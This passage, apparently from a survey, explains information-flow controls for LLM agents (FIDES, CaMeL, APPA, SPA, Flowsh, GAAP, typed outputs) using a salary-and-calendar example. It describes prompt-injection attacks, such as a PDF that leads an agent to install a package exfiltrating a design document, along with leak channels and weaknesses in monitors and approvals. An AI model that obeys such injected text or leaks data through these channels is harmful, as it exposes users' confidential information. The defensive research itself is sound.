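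These results are good evidence that label checks stop hijacked agents, but much weaker evidence about confidential documents. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, never because it was secret, so the scores don't measure how much work an agent could finish if most of the documents it needed were confidential.

Microsoft now includes an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the default label is untrusted but public. This protects against injected instructions, but an unlabelled salary record would count as public. Developers can change the default, and a company that stores confidential data should do so.

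#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. Like FIDES, it separates a main model from a quarantined one that reads untrusted data. According to *SPA*, CaMeL's main model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any of that data. Each value in the program carries a record of its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policies for checking these records.

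CaMeL's fixed program makes it harder to hijack, but the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the plan depend on tool results, but the context then gets a more restrictive label. CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot, such as a rule that a bank account number must come from a particular source, but its security depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

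### Label creep

Joining labels can only make them more restrictive. Suppose an employee asks what the canteen is serving, and the retriever fetches both the menu and a confidential HR memo about meal allowances. The answer comes entirely from the menu, but it is labeled {HR} because the memo was also retrieved, so the employee cannot see it. In a long session with many documents, restrictions build up (label creep) until the agent can release almost nothing.

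#### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to drop the labels of documents that did not influence the answer. Their method first generates an answer $y$ from all the retrieved documents $C$. It then considers a less restrictive label $L'$ and keeps only the documents $C_{|L'}$ that this label covers. If the model would still find $y$ nearly as likely, the other documents were probably unnecessary. The test is

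$$U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid C_{|L'}) \leq \lambda,$$

where $U$ measures how well the model predicts $y$ from the given documents, and $\lambda$ is the loss that the operator will tolerate.

The method runs the model again on the reduced set and returns the new answer, with the label $L'$, instead of $y$. In the canteen example, the model answers again from the menu alone, so the new answer cannot contain anything from the memo, even if the test misjudged the memo's influence.

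The choice of label can still leak information. Suppose Ben asks whether Dana will be at Friday's meeting, and the public calendar lists her as attending. If no confidential document contradicts the calendar, Ben gets the answer "yes". If an HR note says that she will be in hospital, the model's first answer is "no". The calendar does not support that answer, so it keeps the HR label and the system blocks it. Ben can guess from the block that a confidential document contradicts the calendar.

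Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 models, which are now old. On artificial records, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, giving about 16,000 possible combinations. The method identified exactly the right documents for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 13% at best.

The method did worse on pairs of trustworthy and untrustworthy news articles. It chose the right label for 64% to 75% of questions, depending on the model and the retriever. When a less restrictive label was possible, the method found it in 39% to 57% of cases. These ranges are mostly below the "at least 75%" and "at least 50%" given for all datasets in the paper's list of contributions.

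Better accuracy would not help with the average salary, because all four records influence the number 60. The method correctly keeps all four labels, so the answer stays restricted to HR.

#### Recovering from a blocked call

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, leave the strict joining of labels in place and ask what an agent can do after a policy has blocked it. They prove that reading more documents never unblocks a release, since each document can only narrow the set of permitted readers. APPA therefore reports a list of remedies that the operator has registered in advance:

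- An authority can approve one exact call, with its text and recipients fixed. The approval leaves the context's label unchanged and does not carry over to the next call. The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model.
- A registered program can transform the data and give the result a less restrictive label.
- The agent can open a "child branch", a temporary copy of the conversation, and read the restricted document there. If it discards the branch, the main conversation keeps its old label.
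- If the policy requires an earlier step, the agent can complete that step and try again.

The company needs the second remedy for the average. It could register a short program that reads four salaries, returns their mean and labels the result as readable by all employees. This program is a downgrader in Rushby's sense, and it is simple enough to verify.

A child branch can also return a small value in a format fixed beforehand, such as a number or one item from a list. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that checking the format does not declassify the value. The operator still has to state which label the returned value may have.

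APPA also checks the label the context would have after a call. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside party in a single call. A monitor that checks only the label before the call would allow this, because the agent has not read the ledger yet.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA across two benchmarks and three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and the remedies account for much of that completion rate. On 20 multi-step office scenarios, Luna completed 88% of tasks with all of APPA, 56.5% without child branches, and 35% without the list of remedies. No attacks succeeded in the reduced versions either.

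Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the office tasks, while 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured it themselves and their policies did not include several of the rules that the benchmark tests, such as limits on exact recipients.

APPA guarantees that each exception to noninterference has a recorded approval within limits set in advance, but it does not guarantee noninterference itself. If the company registers a program that returns the highest salary instead of the mean, APPA will release 90.

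### Labels that persist between queries

An agent that remembers earlier work can leak a secret long after reading it. Suppose an HR manager asks the agent on Monday to save the team's salaries for later use. On Tuesday, an employee using the same agent asks it to "show the figures from yesterday". If the saved figures have lost their label, the agent may display them.

SPA stores each result's value, its label, and a description of its contents. When a new query arrives, the planning model receives only the description, which an earlier planning step wrote before any tool had run. The description shows that Monday's result contains salaries but doesn't include the numbers. If the new plan uses the result, SPA restores the value with its original label.

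SPA also requires a complete plan before any tool runs and checks labels throughout the plan. This covers implicit flows that FIDES does not. If a step runs only when Dana is on holiday, SPA gives that step the label of Dana's calendar, even if the step uses no calendar data. SPA rejects the whole plan if it would send restricted data to an unauthorised tool.

SPA treats the user's screen as a sink with its own policy. When an item's label does not allow display, SPA replaces the item with a redaction marker and shows the rest of the reply. On Tuesday, the employee would see a marker in place of the salaries. The marker itself can still reveal information. For example, if a plan displays a restricted item only when Dana is on holiday, seeing the marker reveals that Dana is on holiday.

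To test memory, SPA's developers split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five turns. Enabling flow control reduced the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the lost tasks failed because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Attack success was only 0.3% without flow control and fell to 0.2% with it. The fixed plans had evidently already stopped nearly all these attacks, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much protection the labels added. The memory itself worked well with flow control on. When an earlier turn had saved a result that a later turn needed, the agent retrieved it in 89.9% of cases.

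### The missing rule for language models

All these systems assume that a model's output may depend on anything in its context, so they have to give the output the combined labels of everything the model read. An analyser can often see which inputs an ordinary program's result depends on, but a language model processes its whole context together, and nobody yet knows how to compute which parts of the context a given sentence carries information about. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open problem. To avoid overly restrictive labels, FIDES, APPA and SPA keep data out of the context, and Siddiqui and colleagues run the model again on fewer documents.

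The position paper suggests three research directions. One is to replace all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. Another is to remove or alter parts of the input and measure how the agent's actions change. The third is to study the model's internal workings to derive a simpler algorithm that an analyser can track. It is also unclear how finely to label a context, since a single paragraph can combine several sources.

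Better tracking would reduce label creep, letting the assistant answer a question about the canteen after reading an HR memo. It would not authorise the release of the average, because even under an exact analysis, 60 depends on all four salaries. To release it, someone has to approve the calculation and the less restrictive label on its result.

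## Who may authorise a release and who can trigger it

An approved calculation can still leak too much if an attacker chooses its inputs. In the credit-card example from Sabelfeld and Sands, an attacker who picks which four digits the shop logs can collect the full 16-digit card number in four purchases. If the shop always logged the last four digits, repeated purchases would reveal only those four.

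The personnel assistant has the same weakness. The company lets an employee learn one free slot for a meeting with Dana, but an employee who can choose which hour the assistant checks can ask about every hour of the week and reconstruct Dana's calendar. If the assistant always offers the earliest free slot, asking again on the same morning reveals nothing new unless the calendar changes.

### Ownership labels

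Myers and Liskov's decentralised label model records the owners of each piece of data in its label. As Sabelfeld and Sands summarise it, a release is safe if the recorded owner performs it. Jif, a compiler for a version of Java with information-flow controls, implements the model.

To use such labels, the company must decide who owns each salary record. If HR owns all four records, HR alone can release the average. If each employee owns their own record, the average has four owners, and Dana can veto its release.

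But owners rarely release data by hand. If the assistant runs with HR's authority, its answers count as HR's releases, even when a cleverly worded question led it to reveal Dana's salary. A system that uses ownership labels therefore also needs some assurance that attackers cannot abuse a release the owner has set up.

### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification to provide this assurance. They separate a passive attacker, who only observes the system, from an active one, who can also change part of it. Robust declassification requires that if a passive attacker cannot distinguish two memories that differ in their secrets, no active attacker can either.

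To write this as a formula, let $o(M, a)$ be what the attacker sees when the secrets are $M$ and the attacker supplies the input $a$. The system is robust if, for all secrets $M_1$ and $M_2$ and all inputs $a$ and $a'$,

$$o(M_1, a) = o(M_2, a) \;\Rightarrow\; o(M_1, a') = o(M_2, a').$$

If one input fails to separate two secrets, no other input may separate them. The shop that lets customers pick the digits fails this test:

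| Customer's request | Card 4111 2222 3333 7890 | Card 4999 2222 3333 7890 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| last four digits | 7890 | 7890 |
| first four digits | 4111 | 4999 |

Sabelfeld and Sands point out that robust declassification accepts any leak as intended unless an active attacker can affect it. A shop that always logs the last four digits of a card number satisfies this condition, because the customer's request has no effect on the release, but so does a shop that publishes every card number in full. Robust declassification therefore needs a separate policy on what may be released.

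The definition is also too strict for a system that answers questions. Suppose the attacker is an employee and the input is the employee's question. The assistant gives the same reply to "What is today's date?" whether the team average is 60 or 61, but its reply to a question about the average depends on which it is. The assistant therefore fails to meet the definition even if it only ever releases the average, because the employee decides whether the release happens.

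### Endorsement

Endorsement solves this problem by marking a piece of untrusted data as trusted, so it may influence a release. Myers and others built endorsement into a weaker requirement, qualified robustness, which treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. The attacker may then influence that value without violating the requirement.

The company could reduce each question to a choice between "team average" and "free slot", and endorse only that choice. Employees could then trigger either release but not change how it is calculated.

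Endorsing too much removes the protection. If the shop endorses the customer's choice of digits, the attack on the card number satisfies qualified robustness, because the definition allows for every possible choice. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore find that qualified robustness violates their principle of non-occlusion, while ordinary robust declassification satisfies it.

### Documents and users as attackers

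An active attacker against an agent is often someone who writes text the agent will read. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see the model's queries and responses directly.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can run commands on a computer. A user asks it to find published work on a topic and compare it with a confidential design document. One of the PDFs it downloads contains instructions to install a software package for the comparison. The agent installs the package and runs it on the design document, and the package sends the document to the attacker. In the formula, $a$ is the text of the PDF. The agent is not robust, because the attacker learns the whole design with this text but would learn nothing about it with an innocent one.

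An employee who asks the personnel assistant a question could also be an attacker. FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking agent, labels users' messages as trusted by default, so the company would have to change the default to untrusted for employees' questions. FIDES's rule against acting on untrusted data would then apply from the first message, and a trusted component would have to endorse a narrow part of each question before the assistant could do anything consequential.

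### Trusted context or permitted readers

The table calls FIDES's two main policies "trusted context" and "permitted readers". For a tool call that sends data out, the possible results are:

| Is the context trusted? | May all recipients read the data? | Trusted context only | Permitted readers only | Both required | Either is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | send | send | send | send |
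| yes | no | send | block | block | send |
| no | yes | block | send | block | send |
| no | no | block | block | block | block |

The "permitted readers" policy alone still lets an attacker make the agent send messages, but only to people who may read their contents. The "trusted context" policy alone lets the agent send data to unauthorised readers, provided no untrusted text has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues call the latter a form of robust declassification, because one can assume that the release was intentional.

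For example, an HR manager asks the assistant to email the salary file to an outside auditor who is not on the file's list of readers. The "trusted context" policy allows this because the manager chose the recipient. But if the assistant has just read a job applicant's CV, which might contain hidden instructions, the policy blocks the same email.

The assumption that a release was intended is weaker for a language model than for an ordinary program. The assistant might confuse the auditor with a client of the same name and send the salaries to the client. The policy would allow this call because no attacker influenced it, even though nobody intended the release. Costa and colleagues note that models can misinterpret users even when all the data is trusted.

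#### What Flowsh does with the choice

Flowsh extends label tracking to an agent's command line. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and network addresses the command reads, and combines their labels. It checks the combined label against the policy before the command's effects leave the sandbox. For outgoing data, Kim and colleagues require only one of the two policies to hold (the last column of the table). Prudentia, the agent built on FIDES, uses the same rule.

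Operators can change this rule in Flowsh. Each network address has a list of acceptable labels, and the usual list allows both public, untrusted data and secret, trusted data. If an operator deletes the entry for secret, trusted data, Flowsh also stops the agent from sending secrets to unauthorised readers by mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that this may lead to more approval requests and fewer completed tasks.

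When a policy blocks a command, Flowsh can ask the user to decide. It holds back changes to files until the user accepts or rejects them as a group. It cannot take back a network request once sent, so it blocks the request and lets the agent ask for permission to try again. Each permission covers one command and one combination of data label and address.

Kim and colleagues ran 17 office-style tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. They simulated an ideal approver, who refused every call an attacker had influenced and accepted all others. Flowsh completed 88.2% of the runs, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. An agent that had to ask about every call it couldn't prove safe completed 96.1%, with 6.7 requests. With no approver, Flowsh completed 58.8%, and none of 40 attacks succeeded, even though the attackers fully controlled the model's output once it had read their text.

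When the data was secret but trusted, Flowsh completed all 15 runs without asking for approval. When tasks combined secret data with untrusted data, it completed 21 of 27 runs with an approver and 6 of 27 without one. A retrieval agent that searches both a confidential store and the web would usually face the second kind of task.

### How carefully people approve requests

A real user may be much less careful than the ideal approver. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The falling attention is stronger evidence of a problem than the approval rate, because an attack may come late in a long series of harmless requests. The high approval rate may simply mean that most requests are harmless.

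Label tracking reduces the number of approvals an agent needs. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed with o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average across the benchmark. Adding labels to the same agent reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

Flowsh also made few unnecessary requests before an attack. In 39 of the 45 attack runs with an approver, its first request concerned the attack. But Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the information in its requests helps people make better decisions. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may try to manipulate what the user sees in a request.

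Another way to interrupt the user less often is to let them endorse data instead of approving each action. In Prudentia, a user whose email contains ten tasks can endorse the whole email once, and the agent can then carry out all ten without asking again. But the endorsement also covers any other instruction hidden in the email.

### Permissions given by the user

An approval covers one action, but an application also needs a lasting list of permitted disclosures. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, build this list from the user's own answers. Their system, GAAP, assumes that the model, its provider and even the user's prompt may be compromised. It works as follows:

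1. The user's private data goes into a database outside the model. The model receives only the names of the items, such as "date of birth".
2. The model writes a program for the task. GAAP analyses which private items could reach each outgoing call, including calls to the model itself.
3. For each item and recipient, GAAP looks for a stored permission. If there is none, it asks the user and saves the answer, unless the user allows the release just once.
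4. GAAP logs every release. If the agent gives an airline a passport number and later downloads a booking from the same airline, GAAP treats the booking as possibly containing the number.

Stanley and colleagues tested three attacks on 20 tasks, using GPT-5. One attack made an unprotected agent leak the user's social security number in 75% of tasks, and the other two succeeded in every task they applied to. No attack succeeded against GAAP.

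One attack replaced the user's phone number with their social security number, so that the leak looked like ordinary contact details. A language model judge never caught this, and neither did Conseca, which uses an isolated model to write a policy for each task. GAAP blocked the attack because it tracks where a value came from rather than what it looks like. The attack applied to only 10% of the tests.

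GAAP completed 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the unprotected agent. The gap was wider on AgentDojo, at 64.6% compared with 80.1%. Over the 20 tasks, GAAP requested 55 permissions in 39 prompts. When the user's answers were cleared after each task, it requested 85 permissions in 58 prompts.

The quality of GAAP's questions depends on tool descriptions that somebody has to write and check. Without them, GAAP might ask whether to share all the user's files with everyone reachable by email, instead of whether to share `feedback.txt` with one address. GAAP assumes these descriptions are correct, so if one wrongly states that a service never returns a password, GAAP can fail to track the password. GAAP also doesn't protect private data that users type into their prompts.

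A permission for an item and a recipient is too broad for the personnel assistant. GAAP would treat the average as derived from all four salaries, so sending it would require permission to send each salary to the employee. Once stored, those permissions would also let the assistant send the employee Dana's salary alone. HR could avoid this by computing the average itself and entering it as a separate item.

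### Rules from developers and documents

When an organisation owns the data, its developers usually write the policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) has them express it as types in Haskell. The agent must write its actions as a program, and a type checker rejects programs that break the policy. For example, a bibliography agent may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes entries accepts only values of a special type, and only the function that queries DBLP can create those values.

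Zhou and colleagues also tested information-flow policies on tasks from AgentDojo's Slack suite. To simulate severe attacks, they removed the original task from a model's prompt whenever its input contained injected text, leaving only the data with the attacker's instructions. In 735 runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent resisted 425 attacks without the policies and all 735 with them. The policies also blocked some legitimate actions, so the number of completed tasks fell from 523 to 351. Zhou and colleagues say their method misses no violations of the enforced policy, but it does not stop actions that the developers forgot to prohibit.

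Many of an organisation's rules already exist in its documents. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *The AI Agent Code of Conduct*, used language models to extract them. A model read the design documents for an application, copied out each rule and classified it as describing an acceptable or unacceptable input, or an acceptable or forbidden output. Another model removed misquoted or misclassified rules. The remaining rules, with examples, became instructions for a model that checks inputs and outputs while the application runs.

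Kholkar and Ahuja measured the errors by comparing the extracted rules with lists written by security engineers. The best model, o1, found 53.3% of the rules for an HR application and 19.4% for a security operations application. The other three models found between 2.8% and 17.8%. Rules about forbidden outputs matter most for disclosure. On these, o1's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken rules, was 33.3% in HR and zero in security operations. These models are old and the study covered only two applications, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

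Enforcing the rules added more errors, so even a complete list of rules would have left many wrong decisions. With finished instructions, GPT-4o classified 71% of HR outputs and 68% of security operations outputs correctly.

Security engineers reviewed both policies and deployed them after minimal changes. Review catches wrong rules more reliably than missing ones, because a reviewer can see a wrong rule on the page but has to know the application well to notice that one is absent. The damage from a missing rule depends on the default. If the policy lists permitted disclosures and forbids everything else, an omission blocks a legitimate answer. If it lists forbidden disclosures and permits everything else, an omission can cause a leak.

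### Conditions on database rows

When the store is a database, a policy can refer to its rows, so nobody has to write a separate permission for each person and item. Finkbeiner, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops*, study a conference system in which reviewers declare conflicts of interest, receive papers, write reviews and discuss them. The reviews are secret, and a logical formula determines which ones each reviewer may learn. For reviewer $a$ and a review $r$ of paper $p$ by reviewer $x$, the condition is

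$$\varphi(a, x, p, r) := \neg \textit{Conf}(a, p),$$

where $\textit{Conf}(a, p)$ means that $a$ has declared a conflict with $p$. The security requirement compares two runs of the system that agree on every review $a$ may learn and on $a$'s own choices. Whatever the other reviews contain, $a$ must observe the same thing in both.

Finkbeiner and colleagues write that reviewers must be able to read the reviews of papers assigned to them. Their formula also lets reviewers read the reviews of papers they were never assigned, as long as they have no conflict with those papers. This fits the property they wanted to check, that reviewers learn nothing about papers with which they have a conflict. To match the written description, the condition would have to be $\textit{Assign}(a, p)$. If a one-line policy can differ from its description, a long policy for a company's documents probably contains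 similar gaps.

Even a policy that says what its author meant can fail because of how people behave. When no reviewer acts on confidential information, the conference system satisfies the requirement. When one reviewer may do so, the tool that Finkbeiner and colleagues built finds a leak:

1. Reviewer 1 declares a conflict with paper A.
2. Reviewer 2 is reviewing paper A, and both reviewers are assigned to paper B.
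3. Reviewer 2 copies the review of paper A into the review of paper B.
4. Reviewer 1 reads it there.

The two could also email each other. Finkbeiner and colleagues suggest separating the groups of reviewers so that nobody with a conflict shares a paper with someone who has the confidential review. If the conference gave all reviewers one assistant with a shared memory, the assistant could accidentally do what Reviewer 2 does, by reading the review of paper A for one person and using it in an answer to another.

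Their method can check a large class of workflows against any fixed number of such colluding participants. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a workflow with loops is secure against an unlimited number of them.

### Release after an event

Some permissions should take effect only after an event. In the conference system, for example, information about a paper stays secret from reviewers with a conflict until the chair sends the acceptance notifications. Chong and Myers, whose work Sabelfeld and Sands describe, put such conditions into the type of a variable. A variable with the type

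$$\ell_0 \xrightarrow{c_1} \ell_1 \cdots \xrightarrow{c_k} \ell_k$$

starts at security level $\ell_0$, and the program may later release it to the levels $\ell_1$ to $\ell_k$. Each condition must hold when the program performs the corresponding release. A shop selling software could give its licence key the type $\text{seller} \xrightarrow{\text{paid}} \text{buyer}$, and the company could give the average salary the type $\text{HR} \xrightarrow{\text{pay round closed}} \text{employees}$.

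Delimited release can express something similar with an escape hatch that depends on public data:

```
declassify(if payment > threshold then topsecret else secret)
```

This hatch releases the more sensitive item only if the payment exceeds the threshold. But delimited release evaluates hatches on the initial memory, so the hatch does not cover a payment that arrives while the program runs. Chong and Myers's types cover this case because the program must meet the condition at the moment of release.

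Sabelfeld and Sands criticise Chong and Myers's definition for applying only to programs that have already passed a type check. It therefore counts the following program as insecure, where `h` is secret and `l` is public:

```
if h > h then l := 0
```

No number is greater than itself, so the program never changes `l` and leaks nothing.

A timed policy also depends on who controls the evidence that the event has happened. If a sales agent learns about payments by reading emails, a forged receipt can trigger the release of the licence key. To make the release robust, the shop has to take the "paid" condition from its own payment system. Similarly, the company's downgrader should read "pay round closed" from a field that only HR can change, and ignore any claim about the pay round in an employee's question or a retrieved document.

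## Releasing typed values instead of text

If the downgrader confirms that the pay round is closed and then sends the employee a paragraph, someone has to check what the paragraph reveals. The company could instead define in advance the values that may leave the system, such as a whole number for the average salary or one of eight hourly slots for a meeting, and build a downgrader that can send nothing else. Programmers call such a set of values a type. A Boolean type allows only yes or no, and an enumeration allows one item from a fixed list.

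### Counting the possible outputs

A short list of possible outputs limits how much one release can reveal. Smith explains why, for programs without randomness, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. Secrets that produce the same output form an equivalence class, and an observer learns only which class the secret is in. Smith's example is a program that publishes the last five bits of a 32-bit secret. Its 32 possible outputs divide about 4.3 billion possible secrets into 32 classes, so it reveals 5 bits.

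In general, a release with $N$ possible outputs carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. This also holds for programs that use randomness, if leakage means the gain in an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try (min-entropy leakage). A yes or no can at most double that chance. For the personnel assistant, the limits are:

| Release | Possible outputs | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
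| One of eight meeting slots | 8 | 3 bits |
| Average salary in whole thousands, from 20 to 200 | 181 | 7.5 bits |
| 200 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | $50{,}000^{200}$ | about 3,100 bits |

The true leak may be far smaller. An answer of 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces) reveals nothing about the store if it would be the same whatever the store contained.

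Every result that an observer can distinguish from the others counts as an output. With eight slots, there are nine outputs if the assistant can also reply that no slot is free, and ten if it can also return an error message. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper on software for running agents, describes a design that avoids extra outputs for failures. A program gives a web page to a model that has no other access and asks it, for example, whether the page reports a certain bug. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and turns any other reply, failure or timeout into "unclear". The page can then pass at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits to the agent that acts on the answer, as long as the timing reveals nothing more. The design is meant to keep hidden instructions from reaching the agent, but the same limit applies to secrets.

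A limit on the number of bits restricts how much information is released, but not which information. If each salary is a whole number of thousands from 20 to 200, the four salaries together take 30 bits, so a 200-token reply could hold all of them a hundred times over. The field for the average holds 7.5 bits, which is exactly enough for Dana's salary. If a model writes her salary, 90, in that field instead of the average, 60, the output still has the right type.

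### Writing the answer from the permitted value

The company can prevent this by having a short trusted program compute the average. A language model can then write the reply, as long as it never receives the records.

Let $m$ be the contents of the store when the question arrives, and let $e(m)$ be the permitted value. Let $q$ be the question and $z$ the public context, such as the assistant's standing instructions. The writing model receives only $q$, $z$ and $e(m)$, and it produces the answer $y$ with probability $W(y \mid q, z, e(m))$. For any two stores $m$ and $n$,

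$$e(m) = e(n) \;\Rightarrow\; W(y \mid q, z, e(m)) = W(y \mid q, z, e(n)) \text{ for every } y.$$

The two sides are equal because the model's inputs are the same in both cases. This is Sabelfeld and Myers's delimited release, applied to the probabilities of answers instead of a single output. This property holds by construction, so nobody has to inspect the model or read its replies to check it.

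The guarantee also holds if an employee tricks the model into ignoring its instructions. The model might then write "Dana earns 90", but it would be inventing the figure. It would write the same sentence just as often if the salaries were 55, 55, 65 and 65, so the sentence is no evidence about what Dana earns.

The length of the reply doesn't affect this limit either. Eisenach and colleagues show this with two agents. A private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, while a researcher agent can search the web but cannot see the project. The private agent sends the researcher a fixed-length question of $k$ bytes. Everything the researcher then sends out can reveal at most $8k$ bits about the source code, however many searches it makes. By the same reasoning, a 200-token reply written from the average reveals at most 7.5 bits about the salaries, rather than 3,100.

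The two cases differ in who writes the message. A model that has read the source code writes the researcher's question, and a 50-byte question could carry 400 bits of information about anything in the project. In the company's case, trusted code determines what the 7.5 bits are about.

The writing model must have no other source of information about the records, so it must not share memory with an assistant that HR uses or have been trained on the salary file. The number and timing of messages must not depend on the secrets either. Eisenach and colleagues warn that their access rights alone don't prove this, and their software does not yet limit the number of bits.

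### When a model chooses the value or the question

Suppose a model reads Dana's calendar and picks the meeting slot itself. If she is free at several of the eight permitted hours, the model could offer Monday at nine when she has a medical appointment that week and Tuesday at nine when she doesn't. Both slots are permitted and free, but the choice reveals whether she has an appointment. Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation could cause this. It could also happen without an attacker, because the model's choice depends on everything it has read.

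*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a downgrader that checks values a model proposes, such as a time interval or a file path. Trusted code puts each value into a standard form, checks it against trusted data, and creates a release that is valid for one destination field. The code rejects a value that breaks the policy, even if it has the right format.

In the company, this check would stop the model from offering an hour when Dana is busy, but not from choosing between two free hours for a secret reason. Using a program that always offers the earliest free slot removes that choice from the model.

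The paper also counts a hash as a narrow release, which may be true for a long document but not for a salary.

A company might want to release a value that no short program can compute, such as whether a performance review is favourable. A model has to read the review and decide. The company then knows only that the answer carries at most 1 bit of information, and this bit could be about anything in the review, including a medical detail.

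The choice of question can leak a secret even when trusted code computes every value. The derivation compares two stores with the same question $q$, so it does not cover this leak. Suppose an agent that has read Dana's calendar sends a colleague the team average if Dana is ill and a free slot otherwise. The company has authorised both values, but the colleague can tell from the kind of value whether Dana is ill. To avoid this, either the employee or a model that has seen only the employee's question must choose which value to request.

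A menu can leak in the same way. Eisenach and colleagues outline a design, not yet implemented, in which a public agent searches the web and returns $N$ options to a private agent, which replies only with the number of its choice. This reply carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or one byte for up to 256 options, however much the private agent has read. But if secrets influenced the text of the options, that text counts as a release too. For example, a menu that lists only the hours when Dana is free reveals much of her calendar before anyone chooses from it. Listing the same hours every week avoids this leak.

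### Typed outputs in FIDES

FIDES can limit a quarantined model's answer to a type. The main model specifies the type with its question, and constrained decoding, which stops a model from generating text outside a given format, enforces it. Costa and colleagues add the type to the answer's label, where a policy can take it into account, and order the types by how much information they can carry:

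$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum} \sqsubseteq \text{string}.$$

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the main model looks only at this answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another hidden variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The emails can therefore influence the main model's plan through only 1 bit of information.

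Costa and colleagues say that a policy could declassify such answers too, since a small output is less useful for smuggling out secrets. But the label records only the type of the answers, not how many have been given. Combining two Boolean labels gives another Boolean label, even though two answers can carry 2 bits. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to identify Dana's salary among 181 possible figures.

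Their experiments provide no evidence about any of this. They left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The main model specified the expected type, but no mechanism enforced that type on the quarantined model's output.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested typed outputs in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They write that Costa and colleagues neither developed nor evaluated the idea. Costa and colleagues did not evaluate it, but their design deserves more credit than this. In Jacob and colleagues' system, the quarantined model may return only numbers, Booleans, items from fixed lists, and short combinations of these. They built three agents with and without this restriction, using GPT-4o for shopping and scheduling and GPT-5.2 for fixing bugs. The table gives the results as percentages.

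| Agent | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks succeeding, free text | Attacks succeeding, typed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

In the scheduling test, the attack was an email that asked for the user's whole calendar, and the unrestricted agent leaked private entries in 63% of conversations.

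The restriction did not reduce performance where a few values were enough. The shopping agent needed two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, and the scheduling agent needed a list of suggested times. The bug-fixing agent received a bug category and some file and line numbers instead of the bug report, and fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the importance of the report's wording.

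These types are meant to keep instructions from reaching the main model, but they may still leak secrets. A 64-bit number cannot contain a command, but it has room for all four salaries twice over. To protect secrets, the company would have to limit each number to a narrow range. An attacker can also mislead the quarantined model into choosing a wrong value, such as a high score for a bad product.

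### Minimum-Necessary Communication

A type restricts a value at the moment of release but not what happens to it afterwards. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) attach conditions that stay with the value. Their protocol, Minimum-Necessary Communication, is for groups of agents that exchange messages, call tools, write logs and share memory. Any of these can reveal a secret even when the final output doesn't.

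#### The contract

Each release has a contract $c = (p, r, F, \ell, \phi, \mu)$, which states:

- the purpose $p$ of the release
- the recipient $r$
- the fields $F$ that it may contain
- its lifetime $\ell$
- the sinks $\phi$, including logs, to which it may go next
- whether an agent may save it in memory ($\mu$).

Before a value is released, a reference monitor checks it against a contract that specifies the recipient, purpose, fields, channel and expiry time. The monitor checks again when an agent forwards the value, saves it or reads it back from memory. Anything derived from the value inherits the contract, which can be tightened but not loosened. This assumes that the agents cannot bypass the monitor when they communicate.

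#### The selection rule

The application supplies a finite set of candidate messages, $D_c$, which might range from a full explanation to a bare confirmation that a task is complete. The software discards any candidate that breaks the contract or doesn't give the recipient enough to do its job. It then sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk:

$$d^* = \arg\min_{d \in D_c} R(d; H, Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \textit{valid}_c(d) = 1, \;\; \textit{need}(d, p, r) = 1.$$

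Here $H$ is the history of earlier releases and $Z$ is the public context. The value of the risk $R$ can come from fixed rules or a trained estimator.

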